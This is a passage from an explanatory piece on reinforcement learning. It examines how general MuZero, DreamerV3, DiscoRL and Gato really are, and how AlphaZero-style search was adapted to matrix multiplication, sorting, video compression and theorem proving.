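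For training, the program picks a stored moment t from past play. It applies h to the observations up to that moment and then applies g to the actions that the player really took over the next five steps. This gives a chain of predictions, which it compares with what happened:

l_t(θ) = Σ_k [ l^r(u_(t+k), r^k) + l^v(z_(t+k), v^k) + l^p(π_(t+k), p^k) ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to 5. The first term compares the predicted reward r with the actual reward u. The second compares the predicted value v with a target z, and the third compares the action probabilities p with π, the result of the search at that moment. The last term is the same as in AlphaZero's loss.

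In board games, z is the final result. Atari games can last for 30 minutes, so MuZero uses an n-step return instead, with n = 10:

z_t = u_(t+1) + γu_(t+2) + … + γ^(n−1)u_(t+n) + γ^n ν_(t+n)

This adds up the next ten actual rewards and then uses ν, the search's estimate, for the rewards after those. The program can therefore learn from a stretch of play before the game ends.

### How accurate are the learned rules?

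Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero's search in Go, which uses a learned model, with AlphaZero's search, which uses the exact rules. MuZero performed as well even when it searched for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, and scores levelled off at around 100 simulations. The researchers suggest that the learned model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go.

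In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained five MuZero models, one each for small-board Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, and added a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. The pictures became less accurate as g ran further ahead. In the board games the predicted sequence stayed close to the real one, but in the Atari games it drifted after about five steps, the number used in training. Small moving objects such as balls and ghosts often blurred or vanished. MuZero still played well because the search averages over many paths and corrects some errors, although very large searches could make play worse.

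These models were much smaller than DeepMind's, and a missing ball in the picture may be partly due to the decoder. Errors were larger in positions from early in training that the finished network no longer encountered, which matters more for generality. AlphaZero's rules are correct even in positions it has never seen, while MuZero's learned rules are most reliable in the kinds of position it has recently practised.

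### Results

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, when both ran 800 simulations per move. Its network was a little smaller than AlphaZero's.

Atari scores are harder to compare because each game counts points differently. Researchers rescale them so that random play scores 0 per cent and a human tester scores 100 per cent. In River Raid, for example, random play scores 1,338.5 points, the human tester 17,118 and MuZero 323,417. MuZero's human-normalised score is therefore (323,417 − 1,338.5) ÷ (17,118 − 1,338.5) = 20.41, or 2,041 per cent, which is also its median score across the 57 games.

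| System | Frames per game | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| R2D2, the previous best | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |

R2D2 and LASER are model-free, meaning they learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict the game. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant designed to learn from less play, searches positions from old games again with the latest network and trains on the improved results. Even its 200 million frames amount to about 39 days of continuous play at normal speed, while 20 billion frames amount to more than ten years.

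The median and mean do not show failures in individual games. MuZero scored above the human tester in 51 games and below in six. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the tester scored 4,753, and almost nothing in Venture. It reached 3 per cent of the human level in Pitfall and 22 per cent in Private Eye, and did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris. If "competent" means at least as good as the tester, MuZero's algorithmic generality covers most but not all of the Atari suite.

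### Sixty games, sixty networks

The appendix on training shows that each game had its own run. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 16 TPUs for training and 1,000 for self-play "for each board game", and 8 for training and 32 for self-play "for each game in Atari". They also plot a separate learning curve for every Atari game. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), DeepMind's announcement of the journal version, also gives the number of frames "per training run".

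The main results therefore come from 60 networks, one for each of the 57 Atari games and three board games. MuZero Reanalyze needed another 57, and repeated runs to check reliability added more.

AlphaZero could not use a single network for chess and Go because the games' formats were incompatible. The 57 Atari games do not have this problem, since they all use the same kind of screen and the same joystick, with 18 possible actions. The Ms. Pac-Man network could take in frames from Pong and return an action, but it would probably play Pong badly. DeepMind could have trained one network on all 57 games, but did not do so in this work. Later researchers trained one MuZero network on several games, with weak results.

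### Is it still one algorithm?

MuZero used the same three functions, the same search rule, five imagined steps and a million training batches in every game. Many other settings differed between the board games and Atari:

| Setting | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per search | 800 | 50 |
| Batch size | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Input | Last 8 positions (100 in chess) | Last 32 frames and actions |
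| Value target z | Final result | 10-step return |
| Loss for value | Squared error | Cross-entropy over 601 possible values |
| Loss for reward | None | Cross-entropy over 601 possible values |
| Discount γ | 1 | 0.997 |
| Random choice of actions in training | Early moves only | Whole game, decreasing over the run |
| Choice of training examples | Uniform | Favours moments with large value errors |

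Several of the differences in these rows are smaller than they look. The final result of a board game is an n-step return in which n extends to the end of the game, γ is 1 and all earlier rewards are zero. Board games need no reward loss because there are no earlier rewards to predict. Using fewer simulations in Atari mainly saved time and had little effect on scores.

The change from squared error to cross-entropy is more substantial. Schrittwieser and colleagues found squared error less stable when scores vary widely in scale, so they chose the loss to suit the kind of game MuZero would play. MuZero Reanalyze changed further settings, including the weight of the value loss and how many times it reuses each position.

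MuZero is best described as one algorithm with two main configurations. One set of hyperparameters covers 57 Atari games, and another covers three board games. Even if a line of code selected the configuration by type of game, people would still have made the choice. The strongest evidence that the algorithm is general therefore comes from Atari, where one configuration succeeded in games as different as a maze chase, a boxing match and a submarine shooter. By contrast, the developers of UNREAL, an earlier system in the comparison, had tuned its hyperparameters for each game.

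### Less prior knowledge, or competence that carries over?

In its announcement, DeepMind called MuZero "a significant step forward in the pursuit of general-purpose algorithms". This is fair, and more careful than "a single system", the phrase DeepMind had used for AlphaZero. Kahn's report also accurately describes MuZero as a single algorithm that can handle both board games and video games.

A chart in the announcement shows the domains expanding from Go alone with AlphaGo to Go, chess, shogi and Atari with MuZero, counting the 57 Atari games as one domain. AlphaGo was given human games, expert knowledge and the rules, while MuZero was given none of these.

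Both trends concern the training algorithm. Each game still needed its own network, so the number of trained networks grew with the number of games, from three for AlphaZero to 60 for MuZero. Needing less prior knowledge makes it easier to start training on a new game, but it does not enable a network trained on one game to play another.

Reducing the prior knowledge a system needs and transferring skill between games can each happen without the other. MuZero needed less prior knowledge, but none of its networks transferred skill to a second game. In experiments by Soemers and colleagues, a network trained on Minishogi did transfer skill to full shogi, but the researchers had supplied the complete rules of both games.

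Learning the rules may even make a finished network less adaptable. If a rule of chess changed, AlphaZero's search could use the new rule at once, but MuZero's would keep simulating games under the old rule until its network had trained on games played under the new one. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from where each system stores the rules.

The chart's "none" is also slightly too strong, because MuZero does without the rules only inside its search. At the start of each search, it still receives a list of the legal moves in the current position, but not in the imagined positions that follow. People designed the board formats and the encoding of moves. They also gave the chess network 100 past positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws correctly, a choice that reflects knowledge of the rule allowing a draw after 50 moves by each side without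 a capture or pawn move. A program that enforces the real rules must still run the training games.

The announcement uses "generalise" in two senses. The word first appears in praise of people's ability to "generalise to new scenarios". Later, the announcement says MuZero can "generalise between actions and situations", because it played Ms. Pac-Man well with only six or seven simulations per move, too few to try every action. That result is evidence of generalisation within one game, by a network trained on that game.

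### DreamerV3: one configuration for more than 150 tasks

MuZero used separate configurations for board games and Atari. DreamerV3, a more general algorithm from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, uses one configuration for a much more varied set of tasks. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested it on more than 150 tasks in eight benchmark suites, including Atari, three-dimensional mazes, simulated robots and Minecraft.

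Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment, but it trains that model mainly to reconstruct what it observes. A second network, the actor, learns to choose actions by training on sequences of about 15 steps that the model predicts, and a third, the critic, estimates the reward that follows. When DreamerV3 plays, the actor picks each action without searching.

The main obstacle to a single configuration is that tasks differ enormously in scale. A reward might be 1 in one game and many thousands in another, and a learning rate that suits the first could ruin training on the second. DreamerV3 compresses large quantities with the function

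symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000,000 into 13.8. It also divides total rewards by their typical spread, but never by less than 1, so that it does not magnify noise when rewards are rare. With these techniques the same loss works for every task, whereas MuZero needed one loss for board games and another for Atari.

Hafner and colleagues held the learning rate, batch size, discount, loss weights and length of imagined sequences constant, but adjusted the replay ratio, which is the amount of training for each step of new experience, to fit each benchmark's budget. The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists ratios from 32 to 1,024. The team also used a smaller network for the robot tasks, where it performed as well as the larger one and ran faster. The configuration is therefore nearly fixed,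 and the exceptions mostly concern the amount of computation.

DreamerV3 outperformed MuZero on Atari at 200 million frames, using much less computation. It was also the first algorithm to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or staged lessons. Finding a diamond requires obtaining 12 items in order, in a new random world each time. Agents found at least one diamond in all ten training runs, but by the end of training they succeeded in only 0.4 per cent of episodes. The researchers also made the task easier by making blocks break faster, because an untrained agent would otherwise have had to hold one button for hundreds of steps by chance.

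Hafner and colleagues again trained separate networks for each task, and they leave "learning a single world model across domains" to future research. Their benchmarks include no two-player board games, so DreamerV3 does not show that one configuration can cover MuZero's full range. But it provides stronger evidence of algorithmic generality than MuZero, because it handles more varied tasks with less variation in its settings.

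### A learning rule discovered by machine

People designed the learning rules of AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3. In DiscoRL, a method developed by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, a trained neural network called the meta-network provides the learning rule. An ordinary agent plays a game and produces action probabilities, along with extra predictions that have no set meaning. The meta-network takes these outputs and the rewards as input and determines how the agent should change.

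The meta-network starts with random parameters, so its first learning rule is useless. A large population of agents then uses this rule, each agent in its own environment. The outer training measures how well the agents perform and adjusts the meta-network so that its rule teaches better. In the notation used earlier, a training run becomes

θ_e = A_φ(e, h)

where φ stands for the meta-network's parameters. Once discovery ends, φ stays fixed and the rule trains new agents.

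Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games and tested it on two other suites, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then discovered a second rule, Disco103, on all three suites, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which they had not used to discover either rule. They report that the rules matched or beat leading algorithms on several benchmarks, and that discovery on more environments produced stronger rules.

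The DiscoRL paper calls its tests of Disco57 on new suites "zero-shot" because the rule received no further training. Each new environment still required a new agent, which learned from scratch under that rule. In Soemers and colleagues' experiments, "zero-shot" meant that the player itself had no further training. DiscoRL therefore produces one general meta-network and many specialised agents. The meta-network can successfully train agents in environments it was not trained on, but it cannot play any of the games itself.

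In Chollet's terms, φ is knowledge that the system has before it starts on a new game. Acquiring that knowledge took a lot of compute. Gaspard (2026) notes in *GREMLIN* that discovering Disco103 used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. But the discovery only has to be done once, and the rule can then train any number of agents.

Gaspard, an independent researcher, also tested the published Disco103 rule with small networks and short training runs. He trained five new agents on each of six tasks and compared them with DQN, a much older DeepMind algorithm. DQN had the higher average score on four tasks (Acrobot, LunarLander, Breakout and Space Invaders), and Disco103 on two (Qbert and Seaquest). Four of the six are Atari games that DeepMind had used to discover the rule, although Gaspard's agents read the console's memory instead of the screen. The results suggest that the rule's advantage depends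 on the size of the agent and the length of training, both of which people still choose. They do not refute DeepMind's results, because scores varied widely between agents and the conditions were far from those for which DeepMind had developed the rule.

His own experiment replaced the human-designed discovery games with 16 generated by random neural networks. Agents learned better with the resulting rule than with an untrained one on all 26 games he tried, but they still did worse than DQN on all six human-designed tasks.

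## AlphaZero and MuZero applied outside games

DeepMind used games to develop algorithms that it hoped to apply to real problems. "The real world is messy and complicated, and no-one gives us a rulebook", David Silver said in the BBC's December 2020 article *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*. DeepMind later tested this hope with four systems. AlphaTensor looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaDev writes short computer programs, MuZero-RC compresses video, and AlphaProof proves mathematical theorems.

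AlphaZero's training loop needs a game, so each team had to turn its problem into one by deciding what counted as a position and a move, and how to score the result.

### AlphaTensor: multiplying matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose we multiply two 2×2 matrices, with entries a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄ numbered row by row. The entries of the product are:

- c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃
- c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄
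- c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃
- c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices the standard way takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that uses only seven. The saving grows with size because the entries can themselves be matrices. If we treat a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, Strassen's method takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such methods into a single-player game called TensorGame. The position is a tensor, here a three-dimensional grid of numbers. For 2×2 matrices it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. Cell (i, j, k) starts at 1 if the product aᵢbⱼ is part of cₖ, and at 0 otherwise. For example, cell (2, 3, 1) starts at 1 because a₂b₃ is part of c₁. The starting position has eight 1s, one for each product in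 the list above.

Each move represents one multiplication. The player chooses three lists of four numbers, u, v and w. The lists u and v give the combinations of a's and b's to multiply, and w gives the entries of the product that receive the result. The game then subtracts uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ from each cell (i, j, k). When every cell is 0, the chosen multiplications give the correct product and the game ends. The player loses one point per move. A player who runs out of moves loses further points, based on how many moves clearing the remaining tensor could take.

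The simplest opening move is u = v = w = (1, 0, 0, 0). It calculates a₁b₁, adds it to c₁ and clears one cell. Eight such moves reproduce the ordinary method and score −8.

Strassen's method can begin with u = v = w = (1, 0, 0, 1), which calculates (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) and adds it to both c₁ and c₄. This move subtracts 1 from eight cells. Two of them, (1, 1, 1) and (4, 4, 4), go from 1 to 0, but the other six go from 0 to −1. The tensor now has 12 non-zero cells instead of eight, yet six more moves can clear it:

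| Move | Multiplication | Where the result goes | Non-zero cells left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | +c₁, +c₄ | 12 |
| 2 | (a₃ + a₄)b₁ | +c₃, −c₄ | 12 |
| 3 | a₁(b₂ − b₄) | +c₂, +c₄ | 12 |
| 4 | a₄(b₃ − b₁) | +c₁, +c₃ | 10 |
| 5 | (a₁ + a₂)b₄ | −c₁, +c₂ | 8 |
| 6 | (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂) | +c₄ | 4 |
| 7 | (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | +c₁ | 0 |

The score is −7. After five moves the tensor has as many non-zero cells as it had at the start, so a player who only tried to clear cells would never find this solution. AlphaZero suits such a game well because it combines lookahead with learned evaluation.

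The number of moves was a bigger obstacle. If each number in the lists can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, even the 2×2 game has 5¹², or about 244 million, possible moves. AlphaZero's network gives a probability for every move, which is impossible with so many. AlphaTensor's network instead generates a sample of promising moves, and the search considers only those. Fawzi and colleagues also designed a new network for tensors and created 5 million practice puzzles by choosing the solutions first.

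They also exploited the problem's symmetries by starting games from many equivalent versions of the same tensor. This brought back the use of symmetry, which DeepMind had dropped from AlphaZero. Google DeepMind (2022) acknowledged in its announcement that the task "significantly departs from traditional games".

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method. The new method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. When the team added a reward for measured speed, it found methods that ran faster than Strassen's on particular chips. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, called the results "more theoretical than practical at this point".

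AlphaTensor was also more general than AlphaZero in that Fawzi and colleagues trained a single agent on many matrix sizes, up to 5×5. They padded the smaller tensors with zeros so that all had the same format. The agent did better than agents trained on one size because it reused what it learned. This is the second step of the scale, where tasks share parameters and sharing them improves performance. The tasks are very similar, though, since the moves and the goal are the same for every size.

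### AlphaDev: sorting and hashing

Large sorting programs repeatedly call small routines that sort three, four or five items. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues looked for shorter versions of these routines in assembly language, the basic instructions of a processor.

In AssemblyGame, the position consists of the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory and registers after the program runs on test inputs. A move adds one instruction, such as copying a value from one place to another. The reward depends on how many outputs are correct and on the program's speed, which the team measured by either the program's length or its running time.

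AlphaDev keeps AlphaZero's search but has a new network, in which one part processes the instructions and another the register contents. The network makes two value estimates, one for correctness and one for speed. Hand-written rules exclude illegal or redundant instructions.

One of its discoveries removes one instruction from the part of a standard routine that calculates the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B is enough.

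AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version. Its routine for five items has 42 instead of 46, and its routine for four items matches the human version at 28. The new routines are now in a standard C++ library, where they made sorting up to 70 per cent faster for sequences of five items and about 1.7 per cent faster for sequences of more than 250,000. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) also reports a hashing routine, used for looking up data, that is 30 per cent faster on inputs of 9 to 16 bytes.

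Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a simpler method that makes random edits to a program and tends to keep the improvements. The simpler method failed when it started from nothing, but when it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed-length routines and used less computation. Those routines went into the library, so that practical success does not show that AlphaZero's method was necessary. AlphaDev was clearly better on routines for lists of varying length, where a shorter program is not always faster.

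Mankowitz and Michi write that AlphaDev shows how AlphaZero can "transfer from games to scientific challenges". The method transferred, as it had across AlphaZero's three board games, but AlphaDev learned sorting from scratch rather than starting from a trained chess network. The paper's test of generality also involved further training "on a set of additional domains".

Sorting and matrix multiplication also require less of the trained network than a game does, because once AlphaDev has found a good sorting routine, anyone can use it without the network. A video compressor, however, has to make good decisions about videos it has never seen.

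### MuZero-RC: compressing video

For each frame of a video, an encoder chooses a number from 0 to 255 that determines how coarsely it stores the frame. A lower number gives a better picture but uses more data. The choices affect one another, because data used on a still opening scene is not available for fast action later, and the encoder uses some frames as references for others.

*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) treats each frame as a turn and each of the 256 settings as a move. The position includes statistics about the whole video, the results for the frames encoded so far, and the target amount of data per second.

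Scoring was harder, because a result that is excellent for a complex video may be poor for a simple one. MuZero-RC therefore competes with its own past results on the same video and target. If it has averaged a quality of 40.0 on a video while staying within the target, an attempt that reaches 40.3 within the target scores +1, and one that reaches 41.0 but uses too much data scores −1. The agent first learns to stay within the target and then to improve the picture, and each improvement raises the standard for the next attempt.

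MuZero-RC keeps MuZero's three learned functions and trains them over the same five imagined steps, but it also learns to predict several measurements of the encoding. Mandhane and colleagues found these extra predictions "crucial for learning the dynamics". They used tree search to help train the network, but for speed they left it out when they tested the finished system and used the network's first choice for each frame.

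They tested MuZero-RC on 3,062 clips from a separate dataset. It needed 4.72 per cent less data than the standard encoder for the same quality, and a version with a slightly different reward needed 6.28 per cent less. These figures use PSNR, a measure of the numerical difference between the original and the compressed picture. With VMAF, a measure of perceived quality, the savings were only 0.53 and 1.88 per cent. MuZero-RC exceeded its data limit in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for the standard encoder.

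Kahn (2022) reported in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* that the saving on YouTube itself averaged 4 per cent, with no noticeable loss of quality. Google DeepMind (2022) described the project as a "first step in applying MuZero beyond research environments". In the published tests, one trained network handled thousands of unfamiliar videos, but they all had the same resolution and a narrow range of data limits.

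### AlphaProof: proving theorems

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical proofs. The user enters short commands called tactics, and Lean shows the current assumptions and what remains to be proved. It also checks whether the finished proof is valid. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) turned proving statements in Lean into a game. Lean's display is the position, and a tactic, written as text, is a move. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score.

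Some tactics split a goal into parts. To prove "P and Q", for example, AlphaProof can prove P and Q separately. If the two proofs need three and five more tactics, the position is worth −5, based on the longer proof, rather than −8. Unlike a chess player, who needs only one good move, AlphaProof must prove every part, so at these positions its search concentrates on the part that looks hardest.

AlphaProof also keeps a single search tree for the whole proof, while AlphaZero chooses a move and then searches again from the new position. AlphaProof discards failed attempts and learns only from completed proofs and disproofs, whereas AlphaZero trains on its losses as well as its wins.

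The most important difference is that AlphaProof's network is already trained when reinforcement learning begins, instead of starting with random parameters. Hubert and colleagues first trained the network, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs. They call the first stage an "essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller supply of formal mathematics.

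AlphaProof also needed a supply of different problems to train on, whereas a chess program can learn by starting every game from the same position. Hubert and colleagues used a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 used for reinforcement learning.

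For especially hard problems, AlphaProof can train further. Gemini produces hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and a copy of the network practises on them. The results on two sets of held-out competition problems show the effect:

| Computation per problem | International Mathematical Olympiad | Putnam (university level) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
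| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of further training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of further training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of further training. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Gemini suggested candidate answers when a problem asked for one. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

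In the first two rows of the table, one trained network solved problems that it was not trained on. This is the third step of the scale within formal mathematics, although competition problems have much in common. Even with further training, AlphaProof solved 20.3 per cent of the Olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 75.7 per cent in number theory.

The last two rows resemble the self-training program that the sceptic imagined earlier, because AlphaProof creates its own practice tasks and trains on them, though with a great deal of prior knowledge and Gemini's help. The result is also a specialist, as Hubert and colleagues say, so AlphaProof trains separately for the hardest problems, as AlphaZero did for each game.

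### How much carried over?

All four systems have a network that proposes moves and estimates results, and all four use tree search in training. The rest varied considerably:

| | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev | MuZero-RC | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Three lists of numbers | A processor instruction | A setting from 0 to 255 | A line of text |
| Goal | Fewest multiplications | Correct and fast program | Better result than its own average | Shortest proof |
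| Main additions | Sampled moves, solved puzzles, symmetries | Two value estimates, rules to exclude moves | Competition with past results, extra predictions | Pretrained language model, translated problems, goals in parts |
| Search in the tested system | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The four descendants show that experts can adapt AlphaZero's design to very different problems, which is valuable. They don't show that the algorithm itself is general, because their developers changed the network, the treatment of moves and often the training targets. MuZero's Atari results are better evidence of a general algorithm.

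None of the four systems could do another's task as published. AlphaDev cannot output a proof, and MuZero-RC can only choose a number for a video frame. AlphaProof comes closest because it reads and writes text. It could be asked to prove a Lean statement that a method with 47 multiplications exists for 4×4 matrices. The obvious proof would be to write out the method, but AlphaProof's training on competition problems gives little reason to expect that it would find one. Its flexibility also comes largely from a language model and human-written problems, which AlphaZero did not use.

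### DeepMind's account today

Google DeepMind's current page, *AlphaZero and MuZero*, describes games as "only ever a proof of principle". It calls both systems "crucial steps to creating general and capable AI systems" and cites faster algorithms and YouTube compression as evidence of their practical value.

The practical claims are mostly sound. According to the page, sorting, hashing and matrix multiplication algorithms from "new versions of AlphaZero" now run trillions of times a day. DeepMind's researchers have published estimates of this size for sorting and hashing. The evidence is weaker for the matrix multiplication algorithms, whose practical use was in doubt in 2022. The phrase "new versions" is accurate, but it fits poorly with the page's claim that the two systems show how "a single algorithm" can discover new knowledge in many settings.

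The word "crucial" is harder to justify, because it implies that general AI systems could not have been built, or would have come much later, without AlphaZero and MuZero. Four specialised applications cannot establish that. AlphaProof does give AlphaZero's method an important role in a broader system, and Google DeepMind (2024) mentioned artificial general intelligence when introducing it, but the method needed another source of breadth.

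Some of the original promise remains unfulfilled. In 2020, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that MuZero's ideas "may pave the way" to robotics, industrial systems and other messy environments with unknown rules. The current page says that both systems "are paving the way" to the same list. None of the four applications involves such an environment. TensorGame, processor instructions and Lean all have exact rules, and researchers can run a video encoder as often as they like.

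### The case for learning from experience

Hubert and colleagues see AlphaProof as evidence for "learning at scale from grounded experience", which means practice in an environment that reliably checks the results. A model that imitates human proofs has few formal examples to learn from and no guarantee that its own proofs are correct. Because Lean provides that guarantee, an agent can try ideas that nobody has written down and learn from those that work, so human examples need not limit how good it becomes.

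AlphaProof learned from human text and proofs before it began reinforcement learning, and its success rate on held-out problems then rose throughout training. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with far more search. AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method without having seen it, and then found better ones.

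David Silver, last author on the AlphaProof paper, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They make the broader case that agents will have to learn mainly from their own interaction with the world, because human data cannot take them far beyond what people already know.

This is a strong argument about how an agent can become better than its teachers at tasks with a reliable check, but many tasks have no such check. Even video compression, where quality and size are easy to measure, needed a carefully designed score. In mathematics, Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth proving. Hubert and colleagues note that research mathematics requires new concepts as well as proofs, and that a sense of which ideas are interesting remains an open problem.

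The argument explains breadth less well. Each of the four systems practised in one kind of environment, and the one with the widest knowledge got much of it from human text. A defender could reply that a single agent could gain experience in many environments. AlphaTensor gives this reply some support, since practice on many matrix sizes improved its results overall, but matrix sizes are far more alike than chess and Ms. Pac-Man.

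## One network trained on many games: Gato, UniZero and ScaleZero

Gato, which DeepMind introduced in May 2022, is a single neural network that plays Atari games, controls simulated robots, stacks blocks with a real robot arm, captions images and chats. Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained its 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). In 2025, *Making Universal Policies Universal* still described Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of sequential decision tasks.

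Reed and colleagues explain what was new in Gato by distinguishing between sharing an architecture and sharing its trained weights. They list MuZero among the methods that reuse the architecture and hyperparameters but learn different weights for each task.

### How one network reads every task

Gato avoids AlphaZero's problem of incompatible formats by converting everything into one long sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text:

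- A piece of text becomes a whole number below 32,000.
- A button press becomes a number from 0 to 1,023.
- A joint angle or motor force is squeezed into the range from −1 to 1, rounded to one of 1,024 levels, and numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.
- An image becomes a row of patches, each 16×16 pixels, and a small network turns each patch into a vector.

One moment of an Atari game is then represented as a sequence of image patches, a separator and a button. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads up to 1,024 tokens and predicts the next one. When that token is an action, the program converts it back into a button press or a motor command.

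The training loss for one sequence s₁, …, s_L is

L(θ) = −Σ_l m(l) · log p_θ(s_l | s₁, …, s_(l−1))

where m(l) is 1 if token l is text or a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. Gato therefore learns to predict what a recorded player did, but not what the screen will show next. Suppose the recorded player pressed "fire" and Gato had given that button a probability of 0.5. The term for this token is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the term falls to 0.11.

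Many tasks look alike at the start, so Gato needs context to tell them apart. In training, a quarter of the sequences begin with an excerpt from another episode of the same task. When tested on control tasks, Gato normally receives part of a successful demonstration before it acts.

### Breadth borrowed from specialists

Gato's loss does not include reward, and Gato never practised in any of its environments. For the simulated control tasks, Reed and colleagues recorded specialist agents, mostly while they were being trained by reinforcement learning. They found it effective to keep only episodes that scored at least 80 per cent of the specialist's eventual score. Algorithms on the first step of the scale therefore produced the training examples for an agent on the second.

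Reed and colleagues score each control task from 0 per cent for random play to 100 per cent for the expert. Gato scored above 50 per cent on more than 450 of 604 tasks, or about three quarters. The 604 appear to include eight collections of text and images as well as 596 control tasks, so the share of control tasks on which Gato passed 50 per cent may be slightly higher. The tasks are also less varied than one might expect from the count, since 254 come from one three-dimensional environment, DM Lab, and another 110 are versions of tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of physics simulations.

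Half of an expert's score is a lenient standard, and the Atari results better show Gato's strength. Gato reached the average human score in 23 of the 51 games in the main Atari set, and the specialists that supplied the recordings outperformed it. MuZero, with a separate network for each game, beat its human tester in 51 of 57 games.

Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on those 51 Atari games alone. It beat the average human in 44 of them, so one set of parameters can hold above-human play for 44 games. In the other seven, the recorded agents had not reached human level either. Gato, which also trained on hundreds of other tasks, beat the average human in only 23. Interference between tasks may not be the whole reason for the drop, because the 51 games made up only 9.5 per cent of Gato's training examples. Reed and colleagues expect a larger network to do better.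 They kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, and average scores rose with size across the three networks they tested, from 79 million to 1.18 billion parameters.

In a second experiment, the team trained one agent for each of the 50 tasks in Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, and then trained a single network of only 79 million parameters to imitate all 50 from recordings of them. The network succeeded in 96.6 per cent of attempts, averaged over the 50 tasks.

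Imitation makes it fairly easy to train one network on many tasks, because every task becomes the same problem of predicting a recorded action. Gato could not replace the specialists, because they had already done the harder work of finding out which actions earn rewards. A new task requires a new specialist or a human demonstrator, and the loss favors the recorded action even when a better one exists. An imitator can sometimes slightly outperform the agent it learned from. After further training on 100 or 1,000 block-stacking demonstrations, Gato did better than the agent that had provided them. But the method includes no systematic way to discover better play. Reed and colleagues note that such a network could in principle be trained by reinforcement learning.

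### New tasks and further training

To test whether training on many tasks helps with a new one, Reed and colleagues removed all data for four tasks before training Gato. Ideally, Gato would have learned each of these tasks from a demonstration in its input, but its 1,024-token input was too short for an informative demonstration. They instead fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a limited number of demonstrations of the new task. The experiment therefore tests how quickly a trained network can become a new specialist, not the third step of the scale.

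They used a version with 364 million parameters and compared different kinds of earlier training:

| New task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright | All data worked best, then data from the same set of tasks |
| Assembling parts with a robot arm | The same order, with smaller differences |
| Collecting apples in DM Lab | DM Lab data alone was nearly enough for the maximum score |
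| Boxing (Atari) | No benefit, and a network with random initial parameters seemed to do better |

The Boxing result is the most surprising, because Gato's data included dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing looks too different from everything else in the data.

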